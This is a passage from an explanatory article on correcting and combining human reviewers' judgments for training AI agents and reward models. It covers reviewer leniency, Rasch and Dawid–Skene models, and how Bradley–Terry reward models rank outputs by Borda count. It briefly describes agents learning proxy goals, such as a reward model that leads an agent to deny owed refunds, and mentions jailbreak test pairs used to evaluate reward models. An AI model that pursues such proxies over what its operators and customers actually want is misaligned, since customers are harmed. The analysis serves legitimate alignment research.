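In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers created labels from a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions a weight of three quarters, then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. On test pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy was 64.5% after training on data where the qualities were uncorrelated and 57.8% where their correlation was 0.9. If the refund agent's detailed drafts are nearly always also apologetic, engineers will have the same trouble telling which quality E likes.

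Overlap is easy to arrange on a small scale. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test language models, six annotators each judged ten regular items and two shared ones. The researchers balanced the regular items so that everyone saw both kinds of imagined user, both pairs of models and both types of prompt. The refund desk could similarly send each manager a few drafts of every kind each week, plus a couple that everyone reviews.

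### Lenient and strict examiners

Random assignment also makes it possible to measure reviewers' severity without double review. When cases are assigned at random, lasting differences in approval rates must come from the reviewers. Economists use these differences in studies called leniency designs.

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, applied the idea at one British lender that makes small, short-term loans at very high interest. When someone applied for a first loan at a branch, a blind rotation assigned them to one of the loan examiners on duty. The examiner could approve or reject the application but had no say over the amount or the interest rate. The data cover 45,507 applications and 254 examiners.

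To measure leniency, the researchers compared applicants of the same nationality at the same branch in the same month. For each applicant, they calculated how much more or less often than average the examiner's other applicants took a loan. On average, 66% of applicants took one. The gap between the strictest and the most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points, but this probably overstates the real difference, since luck contributes to the extremes among 254 examiners. The standard deviation was only 4.7 points. An examiner who measured ten points more lenient raised an applicant's chance of a loan by 7.2 points, and at that rate the 36-point gap would shrink to about 26.

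The rotation seems to have worked. Of 13 applicant characteristics, only having a bank account was clearly related to the examiner's leniency, and that one result could easily be chance. But the assignment was random only within limits. Foreign-born applicants saw only examiners of the same background, so the data can't show how a British examiner would have treated a Polish applicant. The typical group of interchangeable examiners contained two people. Dobbie and colleagues also had to leave out repeat, phone and online applications, which the rotation didn't cover.

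With random assignment, the retailer could go further and test whether A's leniency does any harm. Say A and C each receive 100 random drafts. A sends 90 of them, and 12 of those customers complain. C sends 50, and 4 complain. Since the two sets of drafts are alike apart from luck, A's 40 extra approvals account for the 8 extra complaints:

(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20

The drafts that only A would send lead to complaints 20% of the time, compared with 8% for the drafts that C would also send.

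Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, build a machine learning method on the same principle. A company sees how customers react only to the drafts it sends, so a model that learns from those reactions may be wrong about the drafts that managers rejected. But drafts similar to the ones C rejected went to A, who may have approved them. Chen and colleagues show that this is enough to calculate a model's error rate exactly only if, roughly, no hidden feature of a draft is related both to how much the managers differ over it and to how the customer will react. They consider that assumption too strong. Without it, their method gives a range for the error rate.

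The calculation for A and C also assumes that A would approve everything C approves. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that this means everyone must rank the cases identically and differ only in where they draw the line. D and E clearly don't rank them identically. Differences in skill can also break the assumption, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on radiologists in which skill explained about 40% of the variation in leniency. In court cases decided by several judges, the judges' rankings often conflicted, but not by enough to distort this kind of estimate much. Researchers never see two patent examiners judge the same application, but the retailer could check the assumption by having two managers review each case in a small sample.

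No method of assigning reviewers can remove a mistake that all the managers share. The British lender paid its examiners a bonus that rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with defaults in the first few months. Dobbie and colleagues compared applicants who had only just qualified for a loan, and found that immigrants earned the lender £570 more in the long run than people born in Britain. The examiners had been too hard on immigrants when judged by long-run profit, the lender's own preferred measure, but not when judged by the short-term measure behind their bonuses. The researchers estimate that lending decisions based on predicted long-run profit would have earned the lender over 21% more per applicant. An AI agent trained on the examiners' decisions would have learned to satisfy the bonus scheme, even though applicants were assigned to examiners almost at random.

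## Statistical models that correct and combine verdicts

Random assignment improves only future verdicts. If a company already has years of approvals in which manager C reviewed late returns and manager A reviewed damaged parcels, it can try to correct them with a statistical model. Many-facet Rasch models estimate how strict each manager is and adjust for it. Dawid–Skene models estimate which mistakes each manager tends to make, and use those estimates to infer which drafts were acceptable. Both take more work than counting votes, so it helps to know when counting votes gives the wrong answer.

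### Majority vote

If three managers review a draft, the company can keep the verdict that at least two of them gave. This works well when the managers are about equally accurate and make mistakes independently, as in the earlier example of the December rule.

Equal votes work less well when managers differ in skill. If one manager is right 95% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 82% of the time. The company would do better to follow the best manager alone, if it knew who that was.

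Majority voting also leaves the verdict partly dependent on which managers are assigned. For example, C might approve a borderline draft 50% of the time and A 90% of the time. Two managers like A and one like C would then pass it 90% of the time, but one like A and two like C would pass it only 70% of the time. If only one manager reviews the draft, as with most approvals, the majority verdict is just that manager's verdict.

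Models that track who cast each vote usually do better than simple methods. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) reports that they beat these methods, including majority voting as a source of training labels, on every task where researchers have applied them.

### Severity and quality on one scale

Georg Rasch designed his original model for exams. In that model, a student's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version adds terms for other influences, such as the examiner. For approvals, the simplest form is

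ln(P / (1 − P)) = quality of the draft − severity of the manager

where P is the chance that the manager approves the draft, and the left side is the log-odds of approval. For a draft that A approves nine times in ten and C half the time, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0. The draft's quality is the same for both, so C is 2.2 units stricter than A. (A's drafts gained the same lead in preference pairs that crossed the two managers.)

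The model assumes that this gap is the same for every draft, although it looks larger or smaller in percentages:

| Quality of the draft | A approves | B approves | C approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 55% | 24% | 12% |
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 95% | 88% |

Nobody can observe quality directly, but the company can measure the gap without knowing it. On drafts that both A and C review, the model implies that

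(number only A approves) / (number only C approves) ≈ e^(severity of C − severity of A)

because quality affects both managers equally and cancels out. If they disagree on 40 drafts, and A is the one who approves in 36 of those cases, the ratio is 9 and the gap is ln 9, or 2.2.

In the earlier comparison of A and C, A approved in all 40 disputed cases, so the ratio is 40 to 0 and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Many researchers fit these models with a program called Facets. According to its manual (Winsteps, *Subset connectedness*), two people are securely linked only if each sometimes comes out above the other, either directly or through comparisons with third parties. So even 100 shared drafts may not be enough to measure severity if one manager is always stricter.

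McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied the model to a clinical exam for British physicians. Over nine sittings, 1,259 examiners gave 142,030 marks to 10,145 candidates. Two examiners watched each encounter and marked it without conferring. The model had four terms:

log-odds of a mark = candidate's ability − difficulty of the task − difficulty of reaching that mark − examiner's severity

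Examiners' severity accounted for 12% of the variance that these effects explained, and candidates' ability for 87%. Adjusting for severity and task difficulty would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates: 2.6% would have passed instead of failing, and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. McManus and colleagues acknowledge that the model couldn't estimate how examiners reacted to particular candidates, so the examiners' influence was probably greater than 12%.

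A model of the refund desk with one severity number per manager has the same limit. It corrects only for differences in severity, which were the smaller part of the disagreement among the NeurIPS reviewers.

Estimating each manager's severity also takes a lot of data. In the physicians' exam, the standard error of an examiner's severity was 0.19 after 50 candidates and 0.09 after 200. The examiners' severities had a standard deviation of 0.33, so 50 candidates gave only a rough idea of which examiners were strict.

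### Linking managers who review different work

Suppose A reviews only damaged parcels and approves 90% of the drafts, while C reviews only late returns and approves 50%. To keep things simple, treat all drafts of one kind as equally good. The record then gives two equations:

quality of parcel drafts − A's severity = 2.2

quality of late-return drafts − C's severity = 0

C may be 2.2 stricter than A, with both kinds of draft equally good. Or A and C may be equally strict, with the late-return drafts 2.2 worse. Or C may be 1 more lenient than A, with the late-return drafts 3.2 worse. All three explanations predict the same approvals, so more verdicts wouldn't help to choose between them.

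Linacre (1997) describes the general problem in *Judging Plans and Facets*. The estimates for one unconnected group can all move up or down by the same amount relative to another group without changing how well the model fits. The software still reports a number for each person, but it is one of infinitely many that fit equally well.

Suppose the company also sends 40 of C's late-return drafts to A. A approves 30 and C approves 20. A alone approves 15 and C alone approves 5, a ratio of 3, so C is stricter by ln 3, or 1.1 in log-odds. A's approval rate on late returns is 75%, or 1.1 in log-odds, compared with 2.2 on parcels. The late-return drafts are therefore worse by 1.1, which accounts for half of the apparent gap between the managers.

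Twenty disagreements give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in severity runs from about 0.1 to 2.1, and ten times as many shared drafts would narrow it to between 0.8 and 1.4. The calculation also assumes that A is as strict about late returns as about parcels.

Not every pair of managers has to judge the same drafts. If A and B both judge some drafts, and B and C both judge others, the model can compare A with C. McManus and colleagues tried three sets of three exam sittings, and each set had enough overlap to connect all the examiners. When they used only the last two sittings, the examiners and candidates split into 19 unconnected groups.

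Linacre describes a plan in which each essay is marked only once. Each of 32 students writes three essays, and each essay goes to a different judge, which links the judges through the students they have in common. The plan needs 96 marks, compared with 1,152 if all 12 judges marked every essay, but the estimates are much less precise. A refund desk could copy it by having the agent write several drafts for each request and sending each draft to a different manager. The desk would have to assume that the agent's drafts for a given request are about equally good.

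Random assignment can also replace shared drafts, as it did for the British loan examiners. When assignment is random, Winsteps suggests assuming that each group has the same average ability, which for A and C would attribute the whole gap of 2.2 to severity. If a team leader instead sent the awkward drafts to C, this assumption would attribute the gap to C's harshness even if the drafts caused it.

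In *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022) examined how many shared items are enough to link groups of examiners who assess different students. They studied a practical exam in which eight groups of examiners had assessed 113 medical students, and each student had seen only one group. To link the groups, the researchers filmed a few students and asked examiners from every group to score four videos each. About three quarters of the examiners took part. The researchers then repeated the analysis with fewer videos and compared the resulting adjustments to students' scores with the original ones.

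The median correlation with the original adjustments was 0.93 with three videos per examiner, 0.85 with two and 0.52 with one. These figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller sets came from the original four videos. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments based on two videos with adjustments based on the other two, the median correlation was only 0.58. The correlation for a single video ranged from 0.36 to 0.91, depending on which one they kept. A refund desk that shares a couple of drafts a week should therefore vary them and let them build up before it adjusts anyone's verdicts.

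Even with plenty of links, the model measures each manager's severity only relative to the others. The company still has to decide how strict the agent's standard should be, and the managers' average may not be the standard it wants. If it adjusts every verdict to the average severity of A, B and C, the draft that C approves half the time has a 73% chance of passing. If it adjusts them to C's severity, the chance is 50%. With either standard, the correction can stop the agent from treating late returns as hopeless just because C reviews them.

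### Rating AI output, and AI raters

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses these statistical models to reanalyze ratings that 15 people gave, for OpenAI, to summaries written by various AI models and by humans. By average rating, a model trained to imitate the human-written summaries ranked second, ahead of the models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. After the researchers adjusted for raters' severity and their tendency to choose middling scores, two of the human-feedback models ranked above everything else, including the human summaries. One of the two had happened to get severe raters.

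A company choosing between two versions of its agent could make the same mistake if stricter managers happened to review the better one. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and they had no independent measure of quality to check the new ranking against.

Some versions of the model describe raters in more detail. *VetScore* (2026), which assesses the possible harm in answers to veterinary questions, estimates each annotator's thresholds separately. One annotator may need much more evidence than another to move from a score of 1 to 2, but only slightly more to move from 2 to 3. The thresholds differed substantially between annotators.

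Other researchers have treated AI models as the raters, which matters if a company adds an AI reviewer alongside its human managers. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays. But each model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so a company that checked only the correlations would have missed the difference in strictness.

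Severity also changed in all five comparisons between model versions, by up to 133 points. Asking the same model several times made its score more stable but no more accurate. Calibrating a model on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove, but did not remove its disagreements about particular essays. At a refund desk, an AI reviewer would need to review some of the same drafts as the human managers, and again after each upgrade.

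*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) shows that a single severity number for each rater can miss how that rater's severity varies by question. Nine language models answered the same ten questions that human annotators had answered earlier about social media comments. All nine marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human. But when the researchers added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significantly different from zero. The models were especially likely to label a comment "hate speech" overall, and generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

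The same kind of term could show that B is average overall but strict on late returns. Estimating it would require other managers to review some late returns too, and enough verdicts to fit a separate number for every combination of manager and request.

### Severity that changes over time

The basic model gives each manager one severity for the whole period. If manager C becomes more lenient in the autumn, the model averages the two standards, and its corrections are wrong both before and after the change. Estimating severity separately for each week avoids this but leaves very few verdicts for each estimate.

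Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, takes a middle course. Each period's severity follows a bell curve centered on the previous period's:

severity this week ~ Normal(severity last week, σ)

Each rater has their own σ, which is small for steady raters and large for changeable ones. Suppose C normally approves half of a certain kind of draft, but this week approves three out of ten. This week's verdicts alone suggest that C has become stricter by 0.85. Uto's model would raise its estimate of C's strictness by only part of that amount, and by less if C has been steady in the past.

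If approvals rise just after engineers update the agent, the drafts may have improved or all the managers may have become more lenient. Finding out which would require slipping some old drafts back into the queue.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) allows for two other changes. A rating can depend on the quality of the item the rater judged just before, so an ordinary reply might look poor after an excellent one. A rater's ability to tell good work from bad can also change during a session, through practice or fatigue. This is different from becoming stricter, because a tired manager might approve as many drafts as usual but choose them less well. To use such a model, the company would need to record the order in which each manager saw the drafts.

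### Estimating each manager's mistakes

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Applied here, it treats each draft as either acceptable or unacceptable and gives each manager an error table. The following rates are invented, but if 70% of drafts are acceptable, they produce the running example's overall approval rates of 90%, 70% and 50%.

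| | Approves acceptable drafts | Approves unacceptable drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 78% |
| B | 88% | 28% |
| C | 68% | 8% |

Unlike a Rasch severity, an error table separates strictness from skill. C is stricter than B, but they are equally good at telling acceptable drafts from unacceptable ones, since each approves acceptable drafts 60 percentage points more often. For A, the gap is only 17 points.

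The company doesn't know these rates at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables:

1. Make a first guess at the probability that each draft is acceptable, usually the share of managers who approved it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and calculate each manager's error table.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability for each draft.
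4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, a draft with a 0.76 probability of being acceptable counts as 0.76 of an acceptable draft and 0.24 of an unacceptable one. If C rejected it, the rejection counts as 0.76 of a mistake and 0.24 of a correct decision.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Suppose A and B approve a draft and C rejects it. The chance that a draft is acceptable and gets these verdicts is

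0.70 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.32 = 0.187

and the chance that it is unacceptable and gets them is

0.30 × 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.92 = 0.060

so the probability that the draft is acceptable is 0.187 / (0.187 + 0.060), or 0.76. The other combinations work the same way:

| Verdicts | Share of drafts | Probability acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| All approve | 40.3% | 0.99 |
| Only C rejects | 24.8% | 0.76 |
| Only B rejects | 6.8% | 0.80 |
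| Only A rejects | 2.2% | 0.93 |
| Only A approves | 18.1% | 0.14 |
| Only B approves | 2.7% | 0.37 |
| Only C approves | 0.7% | 0.43 |
| All reject | 4.5% | 0.03 |

A draft does better when only A rejects it, even though A hardly ever rejects anything, because C has approved it. C approves acceptable drafts more than eight times as often as unacceptable ones, whereas A's approval is hardly evidence that a draft is acceptable.

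With these error tables, the model's more probable label matches the majority's in every row, so both methods would label 88% of drafts correctly. The model also measures how uncertain each label is. Half of all the mistakes are on drafts that only C rejected, and engineers could give those drafts less weight in training or ask someone to look at them again.

The tables also help when there is no majority. If only A and C review a draft, the probability is 0.50 when A approves and C rejects, and 0.82 when A rejects and C approves. A single approval raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.95 if it comes from C, but only to 0.74 if it comes from A. These last figures assume that A and C receive equally good drafts, which may not hold if they review different kinds of request.

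### How much review the model needs

Learning the tables requires more overlap between the managers' reviews than using them does. With three managers, there are seven unknowns: the share of acceptable drafts and two approval rates for each manager. If all three review the same drafts, the eight possible combinations of verdicts provide seven independent frequencies, which are just enough to estimate the unknowns but leave none for testing the model's assumptions.

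The company needs some drafts that three managers have reviewed, or some whose correct label it knows. Two verdicts per draft are not enough, however many drafts there are. When each draft goes to two of the three managers, the record would look the same if only 50% of drafts were acceptable and A approved 98% of acceptable drafts and 82% of unacceptable ones, B 97% and 43%, and C 77% and 23%.

A manager who has given few verdicts is hard to model, even when the design is sound. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) extended the Dawid–Skene model to start with estimates typical of similar annotators and rely more on a person's own record as it grows. They tested it on Wikipedia comments, each judged by about ten people. Native English speakers had called 16.9% of comments toxic, compared with 11.8% for non-native speakers, so an annotator's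 group gave the model some early information. A retailer could at first treat a new manager in the legal team as typical of that team, though that manager may turn out to be quite different.

### When the minority is right

Dawid–Skene assumes that every draft has one correct label. The company hasn't yet decided the correct label for the coat that came back three days late, but the algorithm will still produce a probability. If A and B approve the heater apology and only C notices the legal risk, the algorithm will probably count C's objection as a mistake. Some newer models don't assume a single correct label. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, for example, give each text scores on several dimensions, and infer the groups of annotators and the number of dimensions from the data.

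The model also assumes that managers' mistakes are independent given the true label. This is doubtful for borderline drafts, because a draft that confuses A is likely to confuse B. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* addresses this by adding a difficulty for each item. *Violation of conditional independence in the many-facets Rasch model* (2021) shows that Rasch models have a similar weakness, for example when raters judge the same piece of work.

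Ignorance does more damage when managers share it. In a variation on the earlier example, C has read the announcement of the new policy of cash refunds for damaged goods, but A and B have missed it. All three managers review 100 drafts. They all approve 60 good ones and reject 10 bad ones. The other 30 offer store credit instead of cash, so A and B approve them and C correctly rejects them.

The algorithm starts from the majority verdict on each draft and labels 90 drafts acceptable. By those labels, C appears to have wrongly rejected 30 of them, while A and B appear to have made no mistakes. Weighting the managers by these records produces the same labels, so later rounds change nothing. If each manager's reliability is the average of their accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable drafts, A and B score 1.00 and C scores 0.83. The correct scores are about 0.63 for A and B and 1.00 for C.

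The error comes both from starting with the majority's verdicts and from assuming that reviewers make mistakes independently. If the algorithm started from C's verdicts, it would settle on the correct labels. But that solution has a lower probability under the model because it requires A and B to make the same 30 mistakes and avoid the same 10, which is very unlikely if their mistakes are independent. Adding more reviewers who had missed the announcement would only make C look less accurate.

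The company can correct this with evidence from outside the verdicts. If someone checks 10 of the 30 store-credit drafts against the policy and fixes their labels as unacceptable, the algorithm gradually moves the other 20 to the same label. If only five are fixed, it gets stuck at a 0.80 probability that each of the remaining 25 is acceptable.

### Reliability in preference training

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply Dawid–Skene to language model training. They object that standard methods treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-none vote. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), starts from preference pairs that several people have judged. The true label can be "first output better", "second output better" or "tie", so each annotator has a three-by-three error table.

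Once the algorithm has settled, RGPO drops the ties and gives every other pair a weight. It first calculates

s = 1 − H

where H is the entropy of the votes for the two outputs, with more reliable annotators counting for more. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the vote is evenly split. The training weight is then

½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a three-to-two pair has 0.51. An evenly split pair would still have 0.50, so most of the protection against disputed pairs comes from dropping ties.

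Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two public datasets, using only the judgments of helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824. They trained two small models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model, and with two variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows how often answers from one of the models, Llama-3-8B, beat those from older GPT-4 models after training on MultiPref without and with RGPO. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of test questions, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

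| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.55% → 38.30% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| SimPO | 60.45% → 63.29% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| IPO | 42.04% → 42.94% | 51.9% → 53.1% |

The length-corrected scores rose in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and method. The largest gain on MultiPref was for Qwen2.5-7B with SimPO, which went from 73.09% to 80.05%. Some other scores fell slightly, such as the same model's Arena-Hard score with DPO, which dropped from 78.2% to 77.1%.

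Most of the benefit came from the Dawid–Skene labels. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but went back to treating all annotators equally, Llama trained with DPO scored 35.77% and 42.5%, no better overall than ordinary DPO. With the Dawid–Skene labels and no weights, it scored 37.48% and 45.4%.

It is less clear why the labels helped. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% when all annotators counted equally, so some of the gain may come from discarding doubtful pairs. To test this, the researchers removed the pairs about which annotators had felt least confident, which gave 36.08% and 45.2%. These results fall short of RGPO's, but annotators can feel confident and still disagree, so removing the pairs with the closest votes would have been a better comparison.

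The reliability scores can also mislead. On MultiPref, the annotators with very low scores had mostly judged too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a company that ranked its managers this way might penalize its newest manager. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgment on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on for six positions. They found consistent differences between the positions, but a gain on this dataset can't show that the method found the most reliable people.

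The tests measured how good the models' answers were in general. They didn't check the new labels against a known standard, so they don't show how often RGPO overruled an annotator who was right. A refund desk could find out more directly by comparing the written policy with drafts on which the model overruled C.

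## What one reward model learns from conflicting preferences

Statistical corrections can identify managers who make mistakes, but managers who make none may still want different things. Suppose the refund desk now has five managers who compare the agent's drafts in pairs, and engineers train one reward model on all the comparisons. The agent has written three replies to the customer who wants to return a coat three days late. One grants the refund, one offers store credit and one refuses. Three managers rank the refund first, store credit second and the refusal last. The other two rank store credit first, the refusal second and the refund last.

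Three of the five managers prefer the refund to each of the other replies, so it wins under majority rule. A standard reward model, however, scores store credit highest.

### Reward learning as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. At the refund desk, this could be a manager's name, duties or tiredness. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way, with the Bradley–Terry formula, ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it:

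| | Refund | Store credit | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the three managers | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Points from the two managers | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

An output's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison in the training data. The refund wins 60% of the time against either store credit or the refusal. Store credit wins 40% of the time against the refund but always beats the refusal, so its Borda count is 70%, higher than the refund's 60%.

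The proof relies on a property of the training loss, which is lowest when, for every output a,

Σ P(a beats b, according to the model) = Σ P(a beats b, in the data)

where both sums run over the rivals b. So the model has to get each output's total wins right, but not the result for each pair. If the refund had a higher score than store credit, the model would predict more total wins for the refund. But store credit has more (1.4 against 1.2), so it must have the higher score.

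For the five managers, the best-fitting reward model scores store credit 0.31 points above the refund, and the refund 1.24 points above the refusal. It predicts that 58% of managers prefer store credit to the refund, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer store credit to the refusal, when all of them do. The first prediction is 18 percentage points too high and the second is 18 too low, so the errors cancel out when store credit's two percentages are added together.

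The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all possible pairs, and a model that can give any output any score. If one output always won, its best-fitting score would be infinite, so engineers would also need to add a small penalty on large scores. The theorem covers only comparisons. A model trained on approvals and rejections of single outputs learns the average approval rate, weighted by which managers reviewed which outputs.

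### When a compromise breaks a rule

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that Borda count favors outputs most people find acceptable over outputs that some love and others hate. That suits the coat example, because the company hasn't decided how to treat late returns from loyal customers and store credit is no manager's last choice. But critics often object that Borda count rewards blandness, so an agent trained this way might offer store credit whenever managers disagree.

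Suppose the managers have the same rankings as before for the kettle, which the company must refund under its policy. The two managers who rank the refund last have forgotten the December rule. A majority vote would correctly choose the refund, but the reward model would still prefer store credit, and the agent would deny customers money they are owed. The company would do better to check replies against binding rules separately and let the reward model rank only those that pass.

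Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, but the few who qualify need the information badly. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns to give higher scores to answers that leave out the grant.

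More data wouldn't fix this. If half the managers think reply 1 is better by three points and the other half think reply 2 is better by one, reply 1 is better on average. If those sizes were swapped, reply 2 would be better on average, but the comparisons would split 50–50 either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The standard method does rank outputs by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output. That might be true of tiredness, but not of a legal objection to one sentence. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that average reward is the best target when one model has to serve people who disagree, but that reaching it requires information about the annotators.

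### Who compares which drafts

In the coat example, all five managers made the same number of comparisons. More generally, if the managers who favor the refund supply a share s of the comparisons, the refund has 2s expected wins and store credit has 2 − s, so store credit ranks first only if s is below two thirds. If the three managers who favor the refund make 200 comparisons each and the other two make 100 each, s is 75% and the agent learns to give refunds.

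The ranking also depends on how often each output appears in the pool of drafts. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows some outputs to appear more often than others. In this version, an output's Borda count is its chance of beating a draft drawn at random from the pool. If the five managers again do equal work, store credit comes first only when refusals make up more than 20% of the drafts, because its advantage comes from beating refusals. An agent in training would probably write fewer refusals over time, since managers rarely prefer them. Once refusals fell below 20%, a newly trained reward model would rank the refund first, even though no manager had changed their mind.

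Engineers can also change the outcome when they prepare the data. If several managers compare the same pair of outputs, engineers often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. The refund beats both of its rivals, so the agent would learn to give refunds.

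Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and managers may notice this. If the three managers who want refunds started marking refusals, the reply they like least, as better than store credit, the refund would win with 6 points, against 5 for the refusal and 4 for store credit.

### Confidence on disputed pairs

A reward model could at least reflect managers' disagreement by giving the disputed replies similar scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the collections of rated chatbot answers that Huang and colleagues also used. They counted a pair of answers as disputed if people disagreed about which was better and at least one person had a strong preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

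Most of these disputes didn't seem to come from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and often found more than one cause per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes, and ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

The researchers then trained reward models and tested whether disputed pairs had smaller score gaps. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen disputed pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether trained on majority labels or on every vote. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. So the gaps tended, if anything, to be slightly larger for disputed pairs. This may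 be partly because the definition of a dispute excludes pairs on which no one had a strong preference, and those pairs probably have the most similar answers.

Language models acting as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). It named a winner in only 42.6% of the pairs that most people had called a tie, so it could detect when two answers were equally good, but not when people disagreed about which was better.

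These reward models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated the test on those from 2026. Related studies have mostly found similar results. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 opinions on each answer to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences diverged, even among answers of similar overall quality.

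Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared training on majority labels with training on vote shares, where a three-to-one vote counts as 75%. Vote shares made the score gaps smaller. The researchers also measured the Brier score, the average squared error of a model's predicted probabilities. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the vote-share model scored 0.236 on one benchmark of human preferences, while the majority-label model scored 0.295, worse than always answering 50%. On another benchmark, the majority-label model did better, scoring 0.194 against 0.209.

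*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that hate-speech classifiers trained on majority labels were overconfident on disputed posts, but it leaves reward models for future work. This overconfidence isn't inevitable, since in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), AI judges trained to predict how human votes would split gave much more accurate probabilities than judges that were only given instructions.

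At the refund desk, a reward model could therefore rate brief replies as clearly better than long ones, even though D and E have always disagreed about length. Reinforcement learning would then push the agent toward brevity as strongly as toward refunding the correct amount.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest making the reward model predict a range of scores for each output, a method they call distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output, and

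P(output 1 preferred to output 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. If output 1 leads by one point and both standard deviations are 0.5, output 1 has a 92% chance of being preferred. With standard deviations of 2, the chance is only 64%. A second, "categorical" version predicts how likely each of ten possible scores is, so it can represent an output that half the managers love and half hate.

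They tested both on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used. The type of request would have shown whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the other criterion.

The researchers first found a way to detect hidden context. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than from the predicted spread around each one. For the mean-and-standard-deviation model, r² was 0.89 with only the helpfulness labels and 0.77 with only the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both. A company could run the same check on verdicts from customer care and legal. If r² fell sharply when engineers pooled them, the two departments would probably be applying different criteria.

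The second result concerned jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The researchers had 187 pairs of answers to such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. They also tried scoring each answer cautiously, by the 1st percentile of its predicted range, which is close to the worst score it might deserve.

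| Labels | Score used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
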